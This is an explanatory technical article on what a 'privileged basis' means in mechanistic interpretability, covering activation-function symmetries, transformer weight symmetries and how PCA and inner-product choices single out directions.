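# Three senses of a privileged basis in neural networks: architectural, statistical and analyst-relative

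## What is a privileged basis?

A privileged basis is a set of axes for describing a neural network's internal state that stands out in some respect from the other possible sets. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internals of trained networks to work out how they compute their outputs. A layer's state is a list of numbers, and infinitely many sets of axes describe it equally well, so researchers have to choose which directions to examine. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia et al., 2026) points out that if a language model's axes are arbitrary, studying its units one by one reveals nothing that studying random directions would not. If the axes aren't arbitrary, methods that ignore them miss real structure. Researchers use "privileged" for at least three different properties, and a basis can have one of them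 without the others.

### Arrows and axes

For each input, a layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. One can treat this list as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A basis is a set of just enough axes to describe every arrow in that space. Every layer has a native basis, with one axis per stored number, or unit, because a computer has to store the numbers in some order.

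Suppose a layer has two units, and some input gives them the values 3 and 4. We can draw these values as an arrow from the origin to the point (3, 4), which has length 5. If we turn the axes 45 degrees anticlockwise and leave the arrow where it is, its coordinates become about 4.95 and 0.71. If we turn the axes a little further, until one of them lies along the arrow, the coordinates become 5 and 0. Turning the axes like this is called a rotation, and it is one kind of orthogonal transformation, a term that also covers mirror flips. A rotation changes the coordinates but keeps all lengths and angles, so the distance between the arrows for any two inputs stays the same.

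A statement like "only one unit is active on this input" therefore depends on the axes as well as the arrow. In the example, it was false on the native axes and true on the last set. "These two inputs put the layer in nearby states" depends only on the arrows. Debates about privileged bases are about when axis-dependent statements describe the network and when they describe only how someone stored the numbers.

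### Neurons, the residual stream and features

Most of the argument concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a series of layers that communicate through a shared channel, the residual stream. The stream is a running sum. It starts as a vector representing the current token (a word or piece of a word), and each layer reads from it through a matrix, computes something, and adds the result back. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on one position at a time. An MLP block multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The simplest such nonlinear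 function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

In the stricter usage, a neuron is a native axis on which one of these number-by-number functions acts. A typical MLP block has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The stream has units too, but no such function acts on them one at a time. De Varda and colleagues use the word more broadly and call the stream's units neurons as well.

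Interpretability researchers mostly care about features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the language of a text. A feature direction is a direction in activation space that stands for one such property. The textbook example comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as if one direction represented gender. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) assigns each feature $i$ a direction $W_i$. When several features are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the layer's state is the sum $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \ldots$ Some feature directions coincide with neurons, as with the curve detectors in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1, but the formula doesn't require them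 to.

The notation makes the definition of a feature look more settled than it is. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as arbitrary functions of the input, which is far too broad, and as properties humans can understand, which excludes any that a network might discover before we do. They ended up using a third definition, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They called this slightly circular. It also defines features in terms of neurons, which makes it awkward to use when asking whether features line up with neurons.

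Features can also outnumber dimensions. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. In superposition, a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues trained a very small model to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the model represented only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

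Features arranged in a pentagon interfere with one another. If the five arrows have length one and sit 72 degrees apart, a feature at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and at about −0.81 on the two arrows further round. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a small negative offset can remove the 0.31 readings. Interference is still a problem when several features are active at once, but this seldom happens if features are rare enough.

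A basis has as many members as the space has dimensions, so five directions in a plane cannot be a basis. When people ask whether a network's "feature basis" is privileged, "basis" may therefore be the wrong word, and "set of directions" is safer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) went further in *Softmax Linear Units*, a paper on an activation function meant to make neurons easier to interpret. They concluded that under superposition no basis makes the activations interpretable, and that looking for one is the wrong way to frame the problem.

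The usual tool for finding directions beyond those of a given basis is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model trained to rebuild a layer's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary has more entries than the space has dimensions, and training keeps most of them inactive on any given input. The SAE experiments in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used the SAE with closest to 100 entries active at a time for each layer of Google's small model Gemma-2-2B.

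### Where the term comes from

The current use of the phrase "privileged basis" goes back to the 2021 paper on transformer circuits by Elhage and colleagues, which used it in two senses. Early in the paper, they wrote that the residual stream has no privileged basis because rotating it, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Near the end, they instead defined a privileged basis as occurring when something about the architecture, such as a ReLU, "encourages neural network features to align with basis dimensions". By this definition, they counted tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations as privileged, but not the residual stream or the internal vectors of attention heads. They added that it makes little sense to look at individual "neurons" in the residual stream.

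By September 2022 the two meanings had merged. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) states that something in the architecture, such as an activation function, "breaks the symmetry" between the native axes and other directions, which potentially encourages features to align with those axes. It adds that the resulting neurons often correspond to interpretable features.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. One can check the broken symmetry by reading the network's equations, before any training. The incentive is a claim about training. Presumably a feature with its own neuron can pass through the ReLU without affecting other features, and learning takes advantage of that. Whether the neurons end up interpretable has to be checked by looking at them, and the answer may well differ between an image classifier and a language model. *Toy Models of Superposition* says that a privileged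 basis doesn't guarantee alignment, and calls it a minimal condition for the question of whether a neuron is interpretable to make sense at all. *Softmax Linear Units*, published three months earlier, says only that the nonlinearity makes alignment plausible. But people use the same term for all three claims, so a reader who learns that MLP layers "have a privileged basis" can easily conclude that MLP neurons are meaningful, which is the least secure of the three.

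Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried to explain why a few coordinates of the residual stream take extreme values when, on the earlier argument, no coordinate should differ from any other. To detect the effect, they proposed using kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a Gaussian. They argued that a mean kurtosis above 3 across the coordinates of a layer's activation vectors implies a privileged basis. The test involves neither activation functions nor interpretable features. Both this paper and the 2021 paper are right by their own definitions, although the 2023 title attributes a privileged basis to the residual stream, which the 2021 paper had used as its example of something without one.

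### Three senses

It helps to give the three properties separate names.

A set of directions has *architectural privilege* if operations in the network treat it differently from its rotations. The test is whether the network computes a different function after the layer's state is rotated and the weights on either side absorb the rotation. For the hidden layer of an MLP block, it generally does. For example, ReLU maps the vector (1, −1) to (1, 0) on the native axes. On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same vector has coordinates of about (0, −1.41), and ReLU maps it to zero. Brown, Vyas and Bansal use "privileged" in this functional sense in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, and report that arbitrary rotations of a nonlinear network's representations cannot be inverted, whereas those of a purely linear network can.

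A set of directions is *statistically privileged* if a network's activations on some data are distributed differently along them than along randomly rotated directions. Statistical privilege depends on the data as well as the network, and the privileged directions need not be the native axes. If a cloud of activation vectors is longer in one direction than in others, its long axis is statistically privileged whether or not any unit lies along it. Architectural privilege may well produce statistical privilege, but it might not. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) starts from the expectation that activations will cluster around the directions a network's operations favour, or around their opposites, and then measures whether they do.

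De Varda and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an axis might count as privileged. It might recur in independently trained networks (or in a brain), or it might match an interpretable property such as sentiment or grammatical number. An axis could do either without the other. Both belong to this second, statistical sense because they are facts about how activations vary over a set of inputs, but the matching criterion also needs someone to supply the property.

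The remaining sense is *analyst-relative privilege*, where a set of directions is special only because methods, metrics or displays start from it. The test is whether the specialness disappears when one changes the tool but not the network or the data. For example, a researcher might list the sentences that most strongly activate unit 417 of a residual stream because the data file has a column 417. If the file were rotated without the researcher's knowledge, it would still have a column 417, with its own list of sentences and quite possibly its own plausible interpretation. A direction that an analyst picks on purpose is also, at first, special only because the analyst picked it. Guda, in a LessWrong post on what should count as privileged geometry in a transformer, takes the direction associated with the token the model is about to predict and sorts the rest of the residual stream relative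 to it. Guda calls that direction "an analytical tool" and the resulting groups of directions measurement bins, and holds that geometry should at minimum be statistically distinct from the rest of the stream to count as privileged. This seems right, because an analyst can choose any direction as an anchor, so the case for privilege has to come from what one then measures.

Analyst-relative privilege is hard to prove because the "only" in this definition requires the other two kinds to be absent. Finding no difference in one statistic does not rule out a difference in another. In practice, it works better to assume that any set of axes has only analyst-relative privilege until there is a reason to think otherwise.

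### The rotation control

The standard way to produce such a reason is a rotation control, which runs the same analysis on the same activations along the native axes and along randomly rotated ones, then compares the results. Since rotation preserves every distance between activation vectors, any difference must come from the axes. De Varda and colleagues added an upper bound to this control. They measured how well single axes of a language model match single units of some target, such as another model, using the native axes, random axes, and the best axes an optimizer could find. The native axes are arbitrary with respect to that target if they score the same as random ones, and canonical if they score as well as the best ones. The models they tested fell in between, hence the word "partially" in the paper's title.

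A rotation control repeats a measurement after rotating the activations, so it is informative only if rotation can change the result. Some popular methods for comparing two networks, or a network and a brain, use only the distances between activation vectors. Rotation preserves these distances, so an unchanged score is no evidence that the axes are arbitrary. An analyst's choice of method can hide a privileged basis as well as create the appearance of one.

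Rotating the axes of recorded activations tests for statistical privilege, while multiplying a rotation into the network's weights tests for architectural privilege. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah did both. In their 200-million-parameter transformer, the residual stream's kurtosis was far above 3 on the native axes and almost exactly 3 on random ones. They then trained a variant whose normalization step works the same way along any set of perpendicular axes, and its activations were at least as heavy-tailed. Rotating every weight matrix that reads from or writes to the variant's residual stream barely changed its prediction error. So its native axes were clearly privileged in the statistical sense, even though the function it computed did not depend on them.

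## Which directions does the architecture single out?

Architectural privilege is the easiest of the three kinds to establish because it follows from a network's equations. The architecture has no preferred axes at a layer if changes to the neighbouring weights can compensate for every rotation of the layer's state. If they can compensate for only a few transformations, the architecture singles out whatever those transformations preserve.

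### What a nonlinearity lets through

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, made this test precise. Let $\sigma$ be a function, such as ReLU, that acts on each of a layer's $n$ numbers separately. Its *intertwiner group* consists of every invertible matrix $A$ for which some invertible matrix $B$ satisfies

$$\sigma(Ax) = B\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

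Mixing the inputs with $A$ then has the same effect as leaving the inputs alone and mixing the outputs with $B$. The next layer can multiply its weights by $B^{-1}$ and carry on as before. ("Group" is the mathematical term for a collection of transformations that one can chain together and reverse without leaving the collection.)

If $\sigma$ is the identity, so that the layer is purely linear, every invertible $A$ qualifies, with $B = A$. For almost any other $\sigma$, very little qualifies. The proof starts by differentiating both sides with respect to one input, $x_j$:

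$$\sigma'\Big(\sum_k a_{ik}x_k\Big)\,a_{ij} = b_{ij}\,\sigma'(x_j).$$

Suppose row $i$ of $A$ mixes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Set $j = 1$, hold $x_1$ fixed and vary $x_2$. The right side stays the same, because $x_2$ doesn't appear in it. The left side changes, because the sum inside $\sigma'$ changes and the slope of a nonlinear function isn't constant. So no row of $A$ can mix two inputs, and $A$ can only reorder the units and multiply each one by a number.

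Reordering the units always works, since $\sigma$ is applied identically to each one. For the same reason, the allowed multipliers can be found from a single unit: $\lambda$ is allowed exactly when the function $\sigma(\lambda x)$ is a constant multiple of $\sigma(x)$.

| Activation function | Allowed transformations |
|---|---|
| Identity | Any invertible map |
| ReLU | Reordering, and multiplying each unit by any positive number |
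| GELU | Reordering |
| Sigmoid | Reordering |
| tanh | Reordering, and flipping the sign of any unit |

Positive multipliers work for ReLU because scaling its input by a positive number scales its output by the same number. Negative multipliers fail because they change which half of the inputs ReLU sets to zero. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in GPT-2 and other models, multiplies $x$ by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $x$. Its bend near zero has a fixed width, so scaling the input changes the shape of the output, and only $\lambda = 1$ works. The mismatch is fairly small. For standard Gaussian inputs, Godfrey and colleagues calculated that the typical gap between $\text{GELU}(\lambda x)$ and $\lambda\,\text{GELU}(x)$ is about $0.127\lambda$ for large $\lambda$.

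Tanh is not on the list, but we can apply the one-unit question to it. Tanh levels off at 1 and −1 whatever the scale of its input, which rules out stretching, but $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$, which allows sign flips. The sigmoid entry is a little misleading. Flipping the sign of a sigmoid's input gives $\sigma(-x) = 1 - \sigma(x)$, which the next layer can undo by changing the sign and adding a constant. The definition doesn't allow for the constant, but real layers have bias terms that supply one. A sigmoid network therefore has the same sign freedom as a tanh network, as expected, since the two functions differ only by shifting and rescaling.

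### Why a rotation fails

A rotation generally mixes units, so the proof rules it out. For example, ReLU maps both (1, −1) and (1, 0) to (1, 0). If both vectors are first rotated 45 degrees anticlockwise, they become about (1.41, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), and ReLU leaves them unchanged because neither has a negative coordinate. A matrix $B$ that satisfied the definition would have to send (1, 0) to both (1.41, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), so no such $B$ exists.

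In that case, the rotation separated two inputs that plain ReLU merges, but it can also merge inputs that plain ReLU keeps apart, which is worse for the rest of the network. Plain ReLU maps (0, −1.41) to (0, 0) and (0.71, −0.71) to (0.71, 0). The same 45-degree turn takes these inputs to (1, −1) and (1, 0), and ReLU then maps both to (1, 0). Later layers receive the same vector for both inputs, so no later map, even a nonlinear one, can undo the rotation.

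Godfrey and colleagues checked this on a five-layer image classifier that was about 87 percent accurate on the CIFAR-10 dataset. They transformed the inputs to one ReLU layer with either a random member of ReLU's group or a random rotation, froze the network up to that point and trained the remaining layers for another 50 epochs. Accuracy fell much less with members of the group than with rotations.

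### From the group back to the neurons

The same paper proves that ReLU's group consists of exactly those invertible maps that carry the set of neuron rays onto itself, where a neuron ray is the positive half of a native axis. Members of the group do this because reordering swaps rays and positive rescaling slides points along them. Conversely, an invertible map that sends every neuron ray to a neuron ray must be a reordering combined with positive rescaling.

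The second half of the theorem shows that the group of transformations a ReLU layer allows is enough to identify its native axes, and therefore the directions of its neurons. If the whole group preserves some finite set of rays, every ray in that set lies along a native axis, in its positive or negative direction. A ray with two nonzero coordinates, such as the one through (1, 1), cannot be in the set, because multiplying the first coordinate by 2, 3, 4 and so on gives rays through (2, 1), (3, 1), (4, 1) and infinitely many others.

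This second half depends on ReLU's freedom of scale and does not carry over to GELU. GELU's group contains only reorderings of the neurons, and a layer has finitely many of these, so every ray belongs to some finite set that the group preserves. The ray through (1, 1, …, 1) is preserved by itself. GELU's neuron axes are still special, for the simpler reason that GELU acts on one native coordinate at a time, but seeing this requires looking at the function as well as its group.

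Every member of an intertwiner group gives a network symmetry. Multiplying a layer's incoming weights and biases by $A$ and the next layer's weights by $B^{-1}$ leaves the network's function unchanged but multiplies the layer's activations by $B$. In a ReLU network, for instance, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activation ten times larger on every input without changing the network's output. The order of ReLU neurons and the relative scales of their activations are therefore conventions, but their axes are not.

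### The same test at different sites in a transformer

A transformer applies functions to each number separately in only a few places, and much of its computation is linear, so the directions the architecture singles out depend on the part of the network. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a single change to the weights can leave one site untouched and distort another. For example, a suitable pair of changes to an attention head's weights distorts the head's internal vectors without altering the residual stream.

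In the table below, $d$ is the number of dimensions of the residual stream and $d_h$ that of one attention head.

| Site | Changes that keep the model's function | What the architecture singles out |
|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden layer with ReLU | Reordering, and positive rescaling of each neuron | Neuron axes, including which end is positive |
| MLP hidden layer with GELU | Reordering | Neuron axes, including sign and scale |
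| Gated MLP hidden layer | Reordering, and any nonzero rescaling of each neuron | Neuron axes, without sign or scale |
| Residual stream without normalization | Any invertible map, $GL(d)$ | Nothing |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotations and reflections, $O(d)$ | Lengths and angles |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | Rotations and reflections that keep the all-ones direction, $O(d-1)$ | The all-ones direction, and lengths and angles among the rest |
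| Attention values | Any invertible map in each head, $GL(d_h)$ | Nothing |
| Queries and keys without rotary encoding | Any invertible map on the queries, with a compensating one on the keys, $GL(d_h)$ | Nothing |
| Queries and keys with rotary encoding | One scaled rotation per pair of coordinates, $(\mathbb{C}^\times)^{d_h/2}$ | Pairs of coordinates |
| Output logits | Adding the same number to every logit | Every axis, one per token |

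### MLP neurons

The hidden layer of a plain MLP block is the case that Godfrey and colleagues analysed, so its group is that of its activation function. Many recent language models use a gated MLP instead. It computes two vectors from the residual stream, applies a smooth function called SiLU to the first, and multiplies the two together number by number:

$$H = \text{SiLU}(g) \odot u.$$

*Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) gives two reasons why a rotation of $H$ cannot pass back through this step into the earlier weights. SiLU acts on each number separately, as ReLU does. The multiplication also depends on the axes, because rotating two vectors and then multiplying them coordinate by coordinate gives a different result from multiplying them first and then rotating the product.

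Gating allows a rescaling that GELU does not. Because $H$ is proportional to $u$, one can multiply any coordinate of $u$ by a nonzero number, even a negative one, and divide the corresponding outgoing weights by the same number without changing the output. The architecture therefore determines the axis of a neuron in a gated MLP but not which end is positive. An analyst who looks only at the inputs on which such a neuron is most positive is relying on an arbitrary sign.

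Bento and Seabra wanted to use rotations to help store a model's numbers in fewer bits. Such storage works badly when a few coordinates are much larger than the others, and rotating the axes can spread the large values out. In the attention layers, they could merge the rotation into the existing weights without adding running time. The MLP lacks the symmetry that would allow a full merge, so part of the rotation had to remain as an extra multiplication, which added between 3.2 and 5.1 percent to the block's running time at the dimensions of LLaMA-2 7B.

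Their results also show that low-precision storage can create privileged axes. At full precision, the rotations left LLaMA-2's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, at 4.08 on a short test passage. Rounding the weights to four bits raised perplexity to 13.22 without the rotations and to 5.45 with them. Rounding is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately, so it singles out the native axes wherever it is used.

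### The residual stream

No such function acts on the coordinates of the residual stream. If there were also no normalization, any invertible matrix $A$ would give a symmetry of the network. We could multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $A$ and every matrix that reads from it by $A^{-1}$, and the network's outputs would stay the same. There would then be no fact about whether two activation vectors were perpendicular, or which was longer, because some choice of $A$ could change the answer.

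Normalization removes part of this freedom. RMSNorm, the version in most recent language models, rescales each vector to a standard length before a layer reads it. Leaving out constants, it replaces $x$ with $x/\lVert x\rVert$. For the next matrix to compensate for a transformation $A$, there has to be a matrix $B$ such that

$$\frac{Ax}{\lVert Ax\rVert} = B\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert} \quad\text{for every } x, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad A^{-1}Bx = \frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\lVert Ax\rVert}\,x.$$

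The second equation says that the linear map $A^{-1}B$ may stretch vectors but never turn them. A linear map can do this only if it stretches all of them by the same factor, because if it stretched two of them differently it would turn their sum. So $\lVert Ax\rVert/\lVert x\rVert$ is the same for every $x$, which makes $A$ a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with one overall change of scale. (In practice, a small constant added inside RMSNorm to avoid dividing by zero rules out the change of scale too, at least strictly speaking.)

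RMSNorm therefore defines lengths and angles in the residual stream but no preferred axes. In a model with 4,096 stream dimensions, it reduces the number of free parameters in the symmetry from about 16.8 million to about 8.4 million, but the remaining symmetries can still rotate any direction into any other.

Standard RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number, but these multipliers usually don't single out the native axes. *Privacy from Symmetry* (Yukhimchuk, Shulga et al., 2026) proves that RMSNorm commutes with every rotation if it has a single learned multiplier, and notes that separate multipliers break this. But separate multipliers usually come just before a matrix, so one can merge them into that matrix and set them all to 1, after which RMSNorm commutes with every rotation. The exception is a model that uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce its outputs.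 Merging the last set of multipliers would then require splitting that matrix in two, so those multipliers do single out the native axes at one point in the network.

The MLP's nonlinearity is a more common source of confusion. It can fix axes inside the MLP blocks without fixing any in the stream that connects them. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that if the MLP's weights rotate along with the stream, the rotation cancels in the first matrix, before the nonlinearity, and the second matrix restores it afterwards. The hidden neurons therefore receive the same numbers as before. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) includes the nonlinearity among the reasons why a full transformer block isn't invariant under a change of basis in the stream, which is true if the MLP's weights stay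 fixed.

Yukhimchuk and colleagues used the symmetry to design a privacy method for people who run a language model on someone else's server but don't want their text read there. The user converts the text to vectors locally, applies a secret rotation, and gives the server a copy of the model's weights rotated to match. In experiments on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, an attacker who compared the unprotected vectors with the model's public embedding table could place the right token among its top ten guesses more than 35 percent of the time. The rotation reduced this to at most 1.3 percent. Perplexity rose by 0.4 percent after fine-tuning, because the method requires the single-multiplier version of RMSNorm. The server can still measure the quantities that RMSNorm fixes, which are the length of each vector and the distances between vectors, and they warn that this information could support stronger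 attacks.

### LayerNorm and the all-ones direction

LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and other older models use, first subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each of them. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) writes this step as multiplication by the matrix

$$M = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\,\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector (1, 1, …, 1). Multiplying by $M$ removes whatever part of the vector lies along the all-ones direction, and after that LayerNorm works like RMSNorm. Only rotations that preserve this direction commute with the subtraction. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) identifies them as the rotations of a space with one dimension fewer. Transformations that reverse the all-ones direction commute with the subtraction too.

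LayerNorm singles out the all-ones direction in the residual stream. This direction makes the same angle with every native axis, so it gives no reason to prefer one unit over another. If every layer reads the stream through a LayerNorm, nothing written along this direction affects what any layer computes.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos et al., 2024), a method for shrinking language models, avoids this restriction. It moves LayerNorm's mean subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which turns the network into an RMSNorm network that computes the same function. After that, any rotation works. The all-ones direction is therefore special only when the network is written with LayerNorm.

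*SliceGPT* also shows that the layers share one rotation of the stream. The method rotates the stream so that the least important directions lie along coordinates it can delete, and the best rotation differs from layer to layer. But each layer adds its output to the stream, so the two must use the same axes. Using a different rotation at each layer therefore required an extra matrix multiplication on the path that carries the stream past the layer, and this multiplication can't be merged into the existing weights.

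### Inside an attention head

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at each position in the text. It compares queries with keys to set each position's weight, takes a weighted average of the values, and passes the average through an output matrix back to the residual stream.

The values go through only linear steps, so any invertible matrix applied to them passes through the average unchanged and can be cancelled by multiplying its inverse into the output matrix. The head therefore fixes no axes, lengths or angles among its values. If several heads share one set of values, as they do in many recent models, they must also share the transformation. Bento and Seabra considered only rotations here because of weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights. Rotations preserve that sum, but other invertible maps generally change it, so training can favour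 some geometries among models that compute the same function.

Queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products. Multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix $\Lambda$ and the keys by $\Lambda^{-\top}$ (its inverse, transposed) leaves every dot product unchanged. François and Ravera allow only rotations here because they apply the same matrix to both sides, but the matrices can differ because queries and keys have separate weights. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof that, apart from rare special cases, these invertible maps and the reordering of heads are the only symmetries of an attention layer without rotary encoding.

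Rotary position encoding, or RoPE, narrows the choice considerably. It groups a head's coordinates into pairs and turns each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The dot product between a query and a key then depends on how far apart the two tokens are:

$$q^\top R(\tau)\,k,$$

where $\tau$ is the distance between the tokens and $R(\tau)$ turns each pair by its own angle. A transformation of the queries and keys now has to cancel at every distance, which means that it has to commute with every $R(\tau)$. Because the pairs turn at different rates, it cannot mix them. What remains is to rotate each pair separately and rescale it, dividing the query's pair by whatever number multiplies the key's. Tran and colleagues proved that nothing else survives on the query-key side, again leaving aside special cases.

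In a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters from 16,384 to 128. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) gives a formula for the combined effect when groups of heads also share their keys. By this formula, a layer with 32 such heads in eight groups has 1,024 free parameters on the query-key side, compared with 524,288 without rotary encoding or shared keys.

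Rotary encoding thus singles out planes but not the axes within each plane. It also doesn't fix lengths or angles across planes. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), whose first two coordinates form one pair and last two another, have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Multiplying the first pair by 3 in every key and dividing it by 3 in every query leaves all the attention scores unchanged but raises the cosine similarity of the two keys to 0.9. Yao and colleagues apply this point to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding some of a model's stored keys according to their cosine similarity. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can lead KeyDiff to discard different tokens.

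### Output logits

A language model outputs one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which the division cancels. No other change to the logits preserves the probabilities.

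The logits have the most strongly privileged axes of any site in a transformer, since they can't even be reordered. Swapping two hidden neurons is harmless if their weights move with them, but swapping the logits for "yes" and "no" makes the model give different answers. The logits are also the only site where we know what each axis stands for without looking inside the model, because the meaning comes from the vocabulary, which people chose before training.

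### Special treatment without meaning

At the hidden sites, nothing comparable gives an axis a meaning. A ReLU network with random weights has the same intertwiner groups as a trained one, and its neuron axes are just as privileged, although it has learned nothing for them to represent. The groups also allow any reordering of the neurons in a layer, so they provide no way to tell a neuron that detects curves from one that responds to a jumble of unrelated things. Godfrey and colleagues offered their theorem only as a potential justification for studying individual neurons, and ran a separate experiment to test whether those neurons are easier to interpret.

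Directions in a trained model's residual stream are not all interchangeable, even if the architecture privileges none of them. Each token's logit depends on how far the final vector points along one direction, given by a row of the output matrix. Rotating the stream rotates that direction too, so the angle between it and the final vector stays the same. These directions depend on the weights, so they can't be found from the equations alone. Training can also depend on the choice of axes even when the finished function doesn't. This happens with the common optimizer Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

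An MLP block treats the neuron directions differently from other directions. This is a good reason to look at the neurons first, but we can't infer from it what, if anything, we will find there.

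## Which directions do activation statistics single out?

Finding which directions a network's activations favour in practice requires running the network on a set of inputs, because its equations don't show this. Each input gives one activation vector, and the simplest thing to measure is how widely these vectors spread in each direction.

### Variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces a dataset's variables with new, uncorrelated ones that successively capture as much variance as possible, as Jolliffe and Cadima explain in *Principal component analysis* (2016). The first principal axis is the direction of greatest variance, and each later axis is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all earlier ones. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the variance along a unit vector $u$ is $u^\top\Sigma u$, and the principal axes are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$.

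If a layer has two uncorrelated units with variances 9 and 1, PCA returns the native axes, with the first unit's axis first. If we multiply the second unit's activations by 3, the variance is 9 in every direction, and PCA no longer singles out any axis. If we multiply them by 6 instead, the second unit's variance becomes 36 and its axis comes first.

When units are correlated, rescaling one of them also turns the principal axes. For two units with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the direction of greatest variance lies at 45 degrees. Doubling the second unit's activations moves it to about 73 degrees. That is about 59 degrees in the original coordinates, so the two analyses pick out different directions.

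*Seven confluence principles*, a chemistry paper that uses PCA, points out that if two principal variances are equal, rotating the two axes within their plane gives equally good axes. PCA software still returns a particular pair, because variances measured on a finite sample are almost never exactly equal. When the true variances are equal, sampling noise determines that pair, and a fresh sample would give a different one.

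A common remedy for the scaling problem is to divide each unit by its standard deviation before running PCA. This removes the effect of rescaling units, but it makes the result depend on the native axes, because it equalizes the spread only along them. With two units, PCA on the standardized data returns axes at 45 degrees to the native ones whenever the units are correlated at all.

How much this matters depends on where in the network the activations come from. In an RMSNorm residual stream, the network's symmetries rotate the principal axes along with the activations. In a ReLU layer, rescaling neurons in ways that don't affect the output can change which axes PCA picks. Attention keys have a similar problem, which Yao and colleagues raise about the PCA plots of keys that accompany KeyDiff.

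### The choice of inner product

PCA compares the variance along directions of equal length, so it needs a rule for computing lengths. An inner product is such a rule, and it also determines angles. The default one multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. More generally,

$$\langle a,b\rangle_M = a^\top M b,$$

where $M$ is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero arrow a positive length. With this inner product, the principal axes are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma M$. If we choose $M=\Sigma^{-1}$, then $\Sigma M$ is the identity matrix and all directions tie. Any cloud that isn't completely flat in some direction is therefore round under some inner product, and changing coordinates to make it round is called whitening. Variance singles out directions only after someone, or something about the network, has settled the inner product.

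One can, for example, subtract the average activation vector for false sentences from the average for true ones. Yao and colleagues point out that this difference in means requires no inner product, because an invertible change of coordinates transforms it in the same way as the data.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for a better-motivated inner product than the default. They started from the last step of a language model, which gives the next word $y$ after a context $x$ the probability

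$$P(y\mid x)\propto \exp\big(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y)\big),$$

where $\lambda(x)$ is the final vector for the context and $\gamma(y)$ is the output vector for the word. Replacing $\gamma$ with $A\gamma$ and $\lambda$ with $A^{-\top}\lambda$ changes no probability, for any invertible $A$. Since the training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, it cannot tell us which inner product to use. RMSNorm does supply one for the stream, but it doesn't follow that the angles between word vectors under that inner product have anything to do with meaning.

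Their alternative starts from meaning. Two concepts are *causally separable* if they can vary freely of each other, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A *causal inner product* makes the directions for every such pair perpendicular. Checking enough pairs to find one directly would be impractical, so Park and colleagues assumed that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. If we learn that a random word is French, for instance, this tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They then derived a family of candidates and used the simplest:

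$$\langle a,b\rangle_C = a^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,b.$$

The derivation leaves $d$ numbers undetermined in a $d$-dimensional space, and they say they have no principle for choosing them. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) notes that using the causal inner product is equivalent to whitening the word vectors and then using the ordinary inner product. The vocabulary's word vectors therefore have equal variance in every direction under the causal inner product, so PCA would not single out any direction.

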